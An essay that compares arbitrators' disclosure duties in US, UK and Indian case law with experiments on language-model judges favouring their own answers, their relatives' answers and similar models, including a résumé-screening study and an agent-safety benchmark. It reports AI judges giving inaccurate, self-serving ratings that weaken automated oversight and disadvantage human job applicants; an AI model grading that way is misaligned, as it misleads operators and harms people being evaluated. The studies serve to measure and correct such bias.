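The US Supreme Court took a strict approach in *Commonwealth Coatings v Continental Casualty* (1968). A painting subcontractor sought money from the insurer that had guaranteed the main contractor's debts. Each side chose an arbitrator, and those two chose a third, an engineering consultant. The main contractor had been a regular customer of the consultant and had paid him about $12,000 over four or five years, some of it for work on the projects in dispute. The subcontractor learned of this only after losing the arbitration.

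Nobody accused the consultant of actual bias, but the Court set the award aside by six votes to three. Justice Black wrote that arbitrators must disclose "any dealings that might create an impression of possible bias". Justice White agreed with the result, but he thought that arbitrators often know their field because they do business in it, and that they need not disclose trivial dealings. American courts have disagreed ever since about which opinion to follow.

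Half a century later, in *Halliburton v Chubb*, the UK Supreme Court separated the two questions that Black had treated as one. It held that Rokison should have disclosed his second appointment by Chubb, but that his failure to do so didn't by itself show a real possibility of bias. The court took into account that English law had been unclear about the duty at the time, and that the later cases were likely to end on a preliminary point, leaving little overlap with Halliburton's. An honest oversight is thus treated more leniently under English law than it was by the US Supreme Court in 1968. The weakness of this approach is that an arbitrator who fails to disclose may face no consequences even if the other side finds out.

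The custom of a trade can also excuse an arbitrator's failure to disclose. EGA Legal's *V & Anor v K (Re Arbitration Act 1996)* (2025) summarises a maritime case in which an arbitrator had not disclosed earlier appointments by the same law firm on behalf of other clients. The High Court found no real possibility of bias and noted that the non-disclosure was consistent with standard practice among London's maritime arbitrators.

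The Arbitration Act 2025 has since made disclosure a statutory duty in arbitrations begun on or after 1 August 2025. Arbitrators must disclose circumstances that "might reasonably give rise to justifiable doubts" about their impartiality. The duty starts when someone approaches them about an appointment and continues through the case. The test is objective, so it requires less disclosure than the Guidelines, whose test is how things look to the parties.

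The Act also treats arbitrators as knowing whatever they ought reasonably to know. Conflict checks at the firm of the Canadian arbitrator David Haigh missed a client that belonged to the same group as one of the parties, and a court would now have to ask whether he should have found the link. But a breach of the duty doesn't automatically lead to removal, and the objecting party still has to satisfy the fair-minded observer test.

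Two Indian cases from 2026 show what can happen when one party controls the appointment. The first, the Supreme Court of India's *Arth Micro Finance Private Ltd vs Shivalik Small Finance Bank Ltd* (2026), began with a notice of appointment in May 2024. The borrower's side objected that the tribunal had close links with the bank. The tribunal still made three interim orders, and the High Court dismissed an appeal against them because it was late. The Supreme Court set the appointment aside for bias and lack of consent in September 2026, more than two years after the notice, according to Choudhury in *Arbitration may rhyme with "arbitrary" but arbitral proceedings can't be arbitrary*.

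In the other case, Axis Bank lent Shikha Ghosh about 1.67 million rupees in 2019, later said that she had defaulted, and won an award against her from a sole arbitrator it had appointed. She told the Delhi High Court that the arbitration had taken place without her knowledge. The judges asked the bank about its arbitrators and learned that this one had handled 4,155 of its cases in five years, an average of more than two per calendar day (Thyagarajan, 2026, *Delhi High Court shocked to find one arbitrator handled Axis Bank's 4,155 arbitrations*). Across India, arbitrators the bank had appointed on its own had issued 76,000 awards in its disputes.

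The judges held that thousands of appointments by a single party would raise justifiable doubts, and criticised the arbitrators for not filing proper declarations. They ordered the bank to explain itself and told the Reserve Bank of India, the banking regulator, to warn other banks about appointing arbitrators unilaterally.

Thousands of cases earlier, this arbitrator had passed the Guidelines' threshold for disclosing repeat appointments. A borrower who saw only her own file could hardly have discovered the pattern. The bank had the figures all along, and they became known because a court asked for them.

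## Experiments on models judging their own answers

A judge model's biases are easier to measure than an arbitrator's. Most experiments so far have tested for self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own answers higher than they deserve.

Bias is hard to measure because a strong model may rank its own answer first when that answer is the best. In the clinical experiment by Ansari and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the eight judges together also put Opus first in 69.3% of their rankings. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of the competing ones, but still placed them higher than the other judges did. Anyone who only counted wins would have missed Qwen's preference for its own answers and found Opus biased on poor evidence.

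Ansari and colleagues summarise two studies from 2024 that set out the main explanations for why models favour their own answers. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed that judge models can recognise their own news summaries and favour them. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri found that judge models rate predictable text more highly than humans do. A model's own writing is usually predictable to it, so on this account it can favour that writing without recognising it as its own.

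### Eight models and 620 clinical questions

Ansari and colleagues tested two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family. The questions came from practising US physicians in 30 specialties. The same eight models wrote the answers and ranked them, with the names hidden. The main measure, Answer Rank Bias, keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge:

$$D_{jq} = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kqj} - r_{jqj}$$

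$J$ is the number of judges, and $r_{kqj}$ is the rank judge $k$ gives to model $j$'s answer to question $q$, with 1 as the best. The first term is the average rank from the outside judges, and the second is the rank the model gives its own answer.

The following examples use invented ranks to show how the bias score works. Suppose the seven outside judges rank a model's answer 3rd, 4th, 4th, 5th, 5th, 6th and 8th, an average of 5, and the model itself ranks it 3rd. The bias is 5 − 3 = +2 positions. If all eight judges rank the answer 1st, the bias is 0, so a model isn't penalized for ranking its own answer first when the others agree. If the outside judges all rank the answer 7th and the model that wrote it ranks it 6th, the bias is +1, even though the model ranked five competitors above itself.

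On average, the judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the outside judges did, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.18 to 1.26. The largest possible shift in a list of eight is seven positions. All eight judges favoured themselves:

| Judge | Answer Rank Bias (positions) | Competing answers ranked below its own | Extra points for its own answer (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | 89.5% | +0.32 |
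| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | 93.7% | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | 73.7% | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | 99.4% | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | 30.2% | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | 56.8% | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | 59.8% | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 18.8% | 0.00 |

The first two columns imply that Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. The table can't be used to rank the models by fairness, because a model whose answers other judges rank near the top can't rank them much higher itself. Other judges ranked Opus's answers at about 2.0, so its bias could not have been much above 1.0, and it was close to that maximum.

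The last column can mislead an operator who looks only at scores. Terra ranked its own answers above nearly all the others. It still gave them 0.75 points less than the other judges did, which looks like modesty but presumably reflects harsh scoring in general.

For 200 randomly chosen questions, the researchers labelled every answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Self-preference fell by 0.094 positions, from 1.24 to 1.15. Among the individual judges, only Opus showed a statistically clear drop. Developers may have trained some models to be careful when they see their own name, though the experiment didn't test this.

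A judge model can favour its own answer without being told whose it is, whereas the arbitrators in Puig and Strezhnev's experiment were biased because they knew who had appointed them. Ignorance of the conflict, which helped the arbitrator in *W Limited v. M SDN BHD*, is therefore a poor defence for a judge model.

The same eight models also played the doctor in 200 simulated consultations, with a model from another company, Mistral, as the patient. The judges ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. Self-preference was about half as large as for single answers, between +0.53 and +0.62 positions, with no clear trend as the conversations got longer (p = 0.17). Qwen 3.5 122B had the best conversations at two turns and the worst at eight. The share of competitors it ranked below itself fell from 72.6% to 29.9%, so its rankings reflected at least some of the decline, but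 at every length it ranked itself higher than the other judges did.

Physicians have not finished checking the answers, so quality has to be estimated from the outside judges' average. Those judges aren't neutral either, because a judge that moves its own answer up pushes others down. If all eight did so equally, this would account for about an eighth of the pooled figure, or 0.15 positions. Each model also answered each question only once.

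A deeper objection is that a model may write clinical answers to its own standard and then grade by that same standard. It would then favour its own answers without trying to win. I doubt this distinction should matter much to an operator, because competing models lose the same number of places either way.

### Judges that get the question wrong themselves

Another way to measure quality is to ask models that have no answer in the contest. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined the verdicts of three such models into a "gold judgment", then subtracted the gold win rate from the win rate that a judge gave itself. In one pairing, Qwen2.5-72B gave itself 52.3% of the wins, while its opponent, Llama 3.1 70B, gave it 50.0%. The gold judgment gave Qwen 54.5%, so by this measure Qwen had underrated itself by 2.2 percentage points, even though the two models' verdicts alone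 would have suggested mild self-preference. The gold judgment is a rough standard, since it agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs.

The smallest models in that study had the highest bias scores. Qwen2.5-0.5B, with half a billion parameters, scored 41.7 percentage points, against 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version. Chen and colleagues concluded that operators should use larger judges. But a very small model may score high because it is unable to judge. Suppose it chooses at random between its own answer and one from a much better model, which deserves to win nine times out of ten. It will pick its own answer half the time instead of a tenth of the time, and so score 40 points for self-preference even though it has no preference for its own answers.

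Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested whether judges prefer their own answers. They took cases in which the judge's own answer had lost to a better one, and replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost. A judge that votes for the other model's answer as often as for its own has no self-preference, even if its verdicts are poor.

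On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 54% chance of being the better answer, compared with about 34% for other models' wrong answers. That gap of about 20 points looks like self-preference. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 33% chance and other models' wrong answers a slightly higher one.

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies in this way, with 37,448 evaluation pairs. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and 44% of the experiments showed no bias or a negative one. The half-billion-parameter Qwen model chose inferior answers close to 50% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing, whether the answers were its own or another model's.

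The rerun of Panickssery's test on news summaries reversed its result. GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for a weaker summary if it had written that summary itself than if another model had. This result rests on fewer than 200 summaries, and another language model, GPT-5, decided which ones were weaker.

The remaining tenth is unevenly spread. Llama 3.3 70B still had a bias of 23 points on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and Qwen2.5-72B had one of 19. In the corrected results, self-preference tends to be stronger in larger models, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found. The correction seems right to me, and it explains the disagreement fairly well, because small models make more of the errors that the older measure counted as bias.

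Ansari and colleagues did not run this check, but poor judging probably does not explain their largest effects. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would give its own an average rank of 4.5. Outside judges gave Sol's answers an average rank of about 4.7 and Terra's about 3.7, so random ranking would have produced a bias of roughly +0.2 for Sol and a negative bias for Terra. The measured biases were +2.94 for Sol and +2.22 for Terra. Random error is a more plausible explanation for the two Qwen models, whose answers ranked near the bottom, where most mistakes move an answer up.

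### Pairs of equally good answers

If two answers are equally good, a judge has no legitimate reason to keep choosing its own. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on such pairs. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers out of 10. Answers within 0.25 points of each other counted as equal. For example, when asked for an easy way to clean a showerhead, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommended tying a bag of vinegar around it, and their answers scored 9.25 and 9.375.

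A choice counted only if the judge made it with the two answers shown in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs. When it compared two other models' answers, it chose a given one 43.4% of the time. The difference, 30.7 points, is its self-preference. Subtracting the second figure removes much of the effect of inconsistent choices, since a judge that often changes its choice when the order changes will also do so when comparing other models' answers.

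Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured others' answers most strongly, choosing its own 22.9 points less often than the baseline.

Judges that were good at identifying the better answer could still be biased towards their own. Yang and colleagues also gave each judge 100 pairs in which one answer was clearly better. LongCat picked the better answer 87 times, more often than any other model, but it was also the most biased. Two versions of DeepSeek's model each picked it 82 times, but the older version had a bias of 2.4 points and the newer one 22.6. An operator therefore can't assume that a judge will be neutral because it is accurate or because its predecessor was fair.

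The definition of equal quality is the weak point because it depends on scores from GPT-5 and Gemini, which correlated only moderately, at 0.66. Three human experts sorted a sample of deliberately difficult cases, and their judgments of which pairs were equal matched the automatic ones 79.8% of the time. A judge whose standards differ from those of GPT-5 and Gemini could appear biased in either direction. I trust the spread between the tested models more than any single model's figure.

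### Whether rubrics cure the bias

Rubrics should reduce self-preference, because a judgment such as whether an answer contains a comma depends little on taste. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges on yes-or-no criteria, including some that a computer program can verify. Looking only at criteria that an answer had failed, they divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own answers by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. If these rates are 15% and 10%, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

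On simple formatting instructions, such as "no commas", 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two were statistically distinguishable from 1. On programming problems, where a judge had to say whether a program would pass a particular test, most ratios were clearly above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20.

That ratio should be read with caution because it compares two kinds of rare mistake. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts on these tests. One possible explanation for the ratio is difficulty, as the few errors in a strong model's programs may be hard for any judge to spot. To check this, the researchers grouped the programs by how often all 12 judges had assessed them correctly. In three of the four groups, GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15.

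This rules out errors that are hard for every judge to catch, but not errors that GPT-5 in particular tends to miss. A model that overlooked a special case when writing a program will probably overlook it again when checking the program, much as authors miss mistakes in their own books.

For criteria that need judgement, Pombal and colleagues used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by humans. Because there was no answer key, they used the majority verdict of five models as the reference. GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of more than 4 points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, gave itself nearly 11. A gap of 4 points can decide the order of leading models. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals produced more self-preference than those about accuracy.

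So rubrics reduce the bias but don't eliminate it. In the same study, judges showed considerably more self-preference when they chose between two answers than when they marked criteria. The details of a rubric also matter. In Ansari and colleagues' experiment, the five broad headings made no visible difference. When the judges ranked answers to 100 of the questions without the headings, the bias was +1.26 positions. Where a program can check a criterion, an operator should use the program instead of the judge model.

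Other changes to the procedure have had partial success. Yang and colleagues had four strongly biased judges pick a separate winner for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority. This cut self-preference by 31.5% on average. Style also contributes to the bias. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same style, Llama 3.1 8B's bias score dropped from 18.7 points to 7.2.

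### Résumés

The experiments described above concern contests between models. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, by Xu, Li and Jiang, examines hiring, where the losers would be people. The study used 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before AI writing tools became common. Several language models each wrote a new version of the short summary at the top, and the rest of the résumé stayed the same. A judge model then saw two summaries for the same candidate and chose the one it considered stronger.

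After statistical controls for length, tone, wording and similar features, the larger models favored their own summaries over the human ones by 67 to 82 percentage points. GPT-4o had the largest gap, which means it chose its own summary about 91% of the time. Statistical controls can't capture everything that makes a summary good, so the researchers also asked human annotators to compare some of the pairs. The three models tested in that part of the study chose their own summaries even where the annotators preferred the human one.

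Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Candidates whose summaries the judge model had written were 23% to 60% more likely to get an interview than candidates with human-written summaries. The gaps were largest in sales and accounting.

It is doubtful, though, that the models prefer their own writing in particular. When judges chose between their own summary and another model's, the results were mixed. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries, but GPT-4o chose DeepSeek's over its own by 39 points before the controls and 18 after them. Measured against the human annotations, none of these preferences between models was statistically significant. A general preference for AI-written prose would explain both findings. An applicant who wrote the summary unaided is at a disadvantage under either explanation, but if the preference is general, a rule that only stopped a model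 from judging its own text would not protect that applicant.

Telling the judges to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the text reduced Llama 3.3 70B's gap from 79 points to 30, but DeepSeek-V3's only from 72 to 60.

### Why the results disagree

Labels can have a far larger effect than they did in the clinical experiment. In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) had leading models choose computer defences on a fixed budget in seven attack scenarios, such as a ransomware campaign. The models then rated one another's plans and the mathematically best plan. The researchers found "moderate self-preference effects", and also that relabelling a poor plan "optimal" could raise its rating above those of strong plans.

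Ansari's labels identified only who wrote an answer, whereas "optimal" is a claim about the answer's quality, which the models seem to have treated as true. Hiding names may therefore do little to reduce self-preference, but operators should still remove anything in a submission that praises it.

Differences between models explain some of the other disagreements, but not all of them, because the same model can give opposite results. Llama 3.3 70B appears in three of the studies:

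| Study | What the judge compared | Result for Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Its own résumé summary and a human's | Favoured its own by 79 points |
| Xu and colleagues | Its own résumé summary and DeepSeek-V3's | Favoured DeepSeek's by 3 points |
| Roytburg and colleagues | Its own wrong answers and other models' wrong answers, general knowledge | Favoured its own by 23 points |
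| Roytburg and colleagues | The same, mathematics | Favoured others' by 4 points, not significant |
| Yang and colleagues | Its own answers and equally good ones, everyday requests | Favoured others' by 15 points |

The opponent clearly matters, since a human-written summary differs from the judge's style much more than another model's does. The task matters too, but having a right answer can't be the only reason, because the general-knowledge and mathematics questions both have one. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that the knowledge questions may let models use a persuasive style they pick up in training, but the researchers didn't test this.

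The format of the verdict probably explains more of the variation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavoured itself more than any other model did in Yang's pairs, but when it marked programs against individual tests, it wrongly passed its own failures 1.78 times as often as those of unrelated models. On HealthBench its ratio was 0.93, which is statistically indistinguishable from no bias. Llama 4 Maverick had a ratio of 1.34 on the programs and 0.71 on HealthBench, so it was too lenient with its own code and too strict with its own medical advice.

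A figure for self-preference is therefore informative only if it is reported with the model version, the task, the format and the opposing models. The figures also don't measure how a judge treats other models from its own developer or models from that developer's competitors. An operator who wants to use a model as a judge can't infer its neutrality from someone else's benchmark, and would have to run the test on a sample of the answers it will grade.

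## Experiments on models judging their relatives

An operator can rule out self-preference by choosing a judge model that has no answer of its own in the comparison. But the comparison may still include answers from the judge's relatives. For example, if GPT-5 grades a small model trained on GPT-4o's answers, the text may resemble what GPT-5 would have written.

### How models can be related

Models in the same family, such as the larger and smaller versions of Google's Gemma 3, usually share a basic design and much of their training text. Developers can also derive one model from another, either by training the original further on new examples (fine-tuning) or by training a separate model on the original's answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call both methods inheritance in *Preference Leakage*. Training on another model's answers can connect models from different companies, even though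 their names don't show the connection.

Models with no known connection can still behave alike, for instance by making the same mistakes on the same questions. Pombal and colleagues suspect that most models are related to some degree, because developers use similar data and train models on each other's outputs. They say that how to define and measure relatedness is an open question.

### Family preference

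Family preference is the extra credit a judge model gives to other models in its family. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) measured it against human scores. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, and both the models and trained human annotators scored the answers. The researchers then estimated the score each judge would normally give an answer of a certain quality, allowing for judges that are harsh or lenient with everyone. GPT and Claude judges gave extra credit to other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Many of the effects were small, but most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, so a small shift can change the models' ranking.

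In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) devised a way to measure family preference without human scores, which are expensive. They used open models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). For each of 194 prompts, one judge from each family compared all six pairings of candidate families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge scored its own text. If a judge picked different winners in the two orders, each candidate got half a point.

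The average points form a table with a row for each judge and a column for each candidate family. The obvious way to look for bias is to compare the scores within a row. The Qwen judge gave Qwen candidates 0.620 points on average and the other families 0.460, a gap of 0.160 that looks like strong favouritism. The Yi judge gave Yi candidates 0.497 and the others 0.501, which looks like no favouritism.

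However, the Qwen candidates were the strongest of the four and the Yi candidates the weakest. The other three judges gave Qwen 0.544 and Yi 0.421. The Qwen and Yi judges each scored their own family 7.6 points higher than the other three judges did.

The algebra is short. Write the average points that judge family $j$ gives candidate family $c$ as

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

Here $b_c$ is the candidate family's general strength, and $\gamma_{jc}$ is whatever this judge in particular adds or takes away. The strengths $b_c$ sum to zero across the four families, and the $\gamma$ terms sum to zero along every row and column. Reading along the row for family $f$ gives

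$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{c \neq f} P(f,c) = \frac{4}{3}\left(b_f + \gamma_{ff}\right)$$

so the candidate's strength is mixed in with the judge's preference. Down the column, every entry contains the same $b_f$, and the subtraction removes it:

$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f) = \frac{4}{3}\,\gamma_{ff}$$

All four families got a lift from their own judge:

| Candidate family | Points from its own family's judge | Average from the other three judges | Column difference (the lift, in points) | Row difference (misleading, in points) |
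|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | +8.4 | +5.7 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | +7.6 | +16.0 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | +7.6 | −0.4 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | +3.4 | +5.6 |

The overall lift was 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4), which somewhat overstates the extra support a typical judge gives its own family. Each judge has a fixed number of points to hand out, so a judge that favours its own family has to take points from the others, which lowers the baseline for measuring those families' own judges. If every judge takes these points equally from the other three families, the overall lift is 4/3 of the average extra support. That average is then about 5 points, and the Llama judge's extra support is little more than 1, which would fit fairly well with Spiliopoulou's finding of no family preference in Llama.

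Awuni and colleagues found that differences in quality, as judged by people, did not explain why the judges favoured their relatives' answers. They had researchers compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. Two annotators agreed on 266 pairs, and 248 of these could be matched to verdicts from all four judges. In a statistical model of those verdicts, the coefficient for sharing a family with the judge was 0.370, which means roughly 45% higher odds of winning. Adding the human verdict to the model should have shrunk the coefficient if relatives' answers were simply better, but it rose slightly, to 0.382. The annotators agreed only moderately well, so they could have missed some difference in quality, but related judges would have to have detected it for it to explain the preference.

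Familiarity explains more of the bias. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of a text, and answers from a judge's own family were about twice as predictable to it, per piece, as answers from other families. When the researchers added predictability to their statistical model, the family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes 61% of the bias, because shared training could make a relative's text both more predictable and more appealing. The researchers also measured predictability on only the first 400 characters of each answer.

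The choice of judges also changed who won. A panel in which one judge shared a family with a candidate reached a different result from a balanced panel, with one judge from each family, in 18.5% of comparisons. Not all of that difference is favouritism, because any change of judges alters some close verdicts. Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of results. The Gemma judge alone disagreed with the balanced panel 58.3% of the time, but mostly because it tended to pick whichever answer came first.

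Order effects may also hide some of the family preference. For 55.4% of pairs, the judge picked a different winner when the order was reversed, and each of those pairs counts as a tie. Among the pairs with consistent verdicts, the lift was 21.1 points. That figure is not a better estimate, because the consistent pairs are a selected group and far more of them came from the Qwen judge than from the Gemma judge.

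The four model families date from 2024, and the experiment included no closed models such as GPT or Claude. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The effect was positive in all 72 variations of the analysis but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points, and leaving out the Qwen judge reduced the overall effect to 3.7 points.

Results for other kinds of judge are less uniform. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judge models that handle images as well as text. Among four models based on Qwen, 9 of the 12 possible preferences for one another were positive, and an older model, LLaVA-1.5, tended to favour successors that reused much of its training process. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) examined a looser relationship, a shared method of generating text. Most language models write one word after another, while diffusion models refine a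 whole passage over several steps. Two of the six judges marked down models of their own type, so a shared method doesn't guarantee favourable treatment.

### Preference leakage

Preference leakage is an inflated score for a candidate whose training data came from a model related to the judge. To measure it, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained three copies of a small model, Mistral 7B, each on one teacher's answers, and did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. The students answered questions from two public benchmarks, and the teachers judged the students' answers in pairs.

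Let $W(i,j)$ be the percentage of comparisons that teacher $i$'s student wins when teacher $j$ is the judge. The preference leakage score for two teachers is

$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W(i,i) - A_i}{A_i} + \frac{W(j,j) - A_j}{A_j}\right)$$

where $A_i$ is the average of $W(i,i)$ and $W(i,j)$, and $A_j$ is the average of $W(j,j)$ and $W(j,i)$. Suppose GPT-4o says that its student beats Gemini's 60% of the time, and Gemini puts the figure at 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is a fifth higher. Gemini's figure for its own student is also a fifth above the average, so the score is 20%.

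Like the column comparison, this score keeps the candidate fixed and changes the judge. It can't show which judge is biased, because it would be the same if GPT-4o's student deserved 60% of the wins and only Gemini were biased.

With Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students showed the same pattern, with scores of 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7% in the same order. The near-zero scores are surprising because GPT-4o and Llama were each judging a student they had taught, but this is possibly because the two models have similar preferences. The score measures only disagreement between the judges, so it would be close to zero if GPT-4o overrated Llama's student as much as its own.

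Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's answers; student trained on the same prompts | 19.3% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's answers; student trained on different prompts | 22.3% |
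| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, a Mistral model that had learned from the judge wrote new answers, and the researchers trained another Mistral student on them. This second student had never seen text by the judge, but it still got nearly the full advantage. In the same-series test, the judges were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro instead of the models that had written the data, and in the different-series test they were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Those older judges were also weaker, so noisier verdicts may account for part of the drop.

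A shared family name is thus a poor guide to how strong the tie between two models is. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured Mistral models two steps removed from them much more than older GPT and Gemini models favoured the students of their newer relatives. But to save money, the researchers ran all of these tests on the pairing of GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral students, which had already shown strong leakage. The order of the results is probably more reliable than the percentages, and both may differ for a pair like GPT-4o and Llama.

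The score also depends on how the student learns. The 23.6% comes from students that learned to imitate their teacher's answers. The score fell to 5.2% when students first learned from human-written answers and the teachers then only indicated which of two further answers was better. It was −2.7% when students received no training and only saw four of the teacher's answers as examples in the prompt. Leakage also rose with the teacher's share of the training data, with no threshold below which it disappeared, so a developer that used another model's answers for only a small part of its training data can't assume that the connection is harmless.

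The judges mostly failed to recognise their own students' answers, identifying them correctly 41% to 53% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. Yet a small text classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer with 82.4% accuracy, against 33% for guessing. The students' writing retains some features of the teacher's, and a judge can respond to these without identifying the author. Hiding names or asking the judge whether it has a conflict would therefore not help here.

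Style accounts for part of the trace. When another model rewrote the answers to remove distinctive style, the score for the GPT and Gemini pairing fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing distinctive formatting had almost the same effect. The score for Llama and Gemini fell less, from 18.8% to 14.6%.

The researchers also tested corrections on pairs of answers that people had already judged, where one answer came from a "student" model trained on GPT-4's output. They measured "error bias", which is how often a judge wrongly chooses its student's answer minus how often it wrongly chooses the unrelated one. Suppose GPT-4 wrongly chose its student's answer in 30 of 100 pairs where people preferred the unrelated one, and wrongly chose the unrelated answer in 12 of 100 pairs where people preferred the student's. The error bias would be 30 − 12 = 18 points.

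Without any correction, the error bias was 17.8. Changing the judge's instructions left it at 18.3, and having the judge reason step by step lowered it only to 15.6. Paraphrasing the answers didn't help either (18.7), which seems to conflict with the results on style, though the judges and answers were different. Only contextual calibration, which estimates the judge's bias from a separate set of examples and then adjusts its scores, made a large improvement, reducing the error bias to 7.3. To use it, an operator would presumably need to know which candidates had learned from the judge, and developers often keep that secret.

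### Models that merely behave alike

A family tree would not capture every tie that matters, according to Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They compared models by their answers to multiple-choice questions, using a measure called CAPA. It asks how much more often two models agree than their accuracy alone would predict:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

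$c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracy. If the expected agreement is 60% and the observed agreement is 80%, the similarity is (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. Two wrong answers count as agreement only if they are the same. The measure also accounts for each model's confidence in each option.

Nine judge models then marked free-text answers from 39 models to the same questions, which came from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test covering 14 subjects. The judges had no answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84 (1 is a perfect match).

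Much of that correlation could be due to ability, since a capable judge resembles other capable models, which deserve high marks. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Qwen2.5-7B got only 41% right on the multiple-choice version and Llama got 51%.

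A judge model can favor similar models without any preference for a familiar style. If it treats a false statement as true, it will accept that statement from any candidate that makes the same mistake. For an arbitrator, the nearest equivalent is a shared professional background, which the rules mostly allow. For a judge model, the effect is measurable and may be as large as that of a formal tie. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, which would make an independent judge harder to find and makes panels less diverse than they look.

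### Safety labels and research papers

Two studies from autumn 2026 checked whether ties like these had distorted the results of actual benchmarks, and found much less.

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents act safely when a task turns risky, for example when shutting down a computer would destroy someone's unsaved work. A panel of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled each action safe or unsafe by majority vote. Because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had also made some of the agents, the researchers took 250 actions from each of four such models, replaced the judge from the same company with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and had the panel vote again.

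The original panel rated Claude Opus 4.6 safe 2.0 percentage points more often than the new panel did. The differences were 0.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.4 each for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All four differences favoured the judge's own company, but every confidence interval included zero. The closest leading and open-weight models were 12.9 points apart, so a bias of at most 2.0 points could hardly have produced the main findings.

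The test is reassuring about the panel, but much less so about the individual judges. Replacing one of three judges can change the outcome only when the other two disagree. If they disagreed about one action in five, a judge that leaned 10 percentage points towards its own company's models would move the result by only 2 points. Three of the four models tested were also judges, so their figures mix self-preference with family preference. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 was related to a judge without being one itself, and its difference was 0.4 points, or one action in 250.

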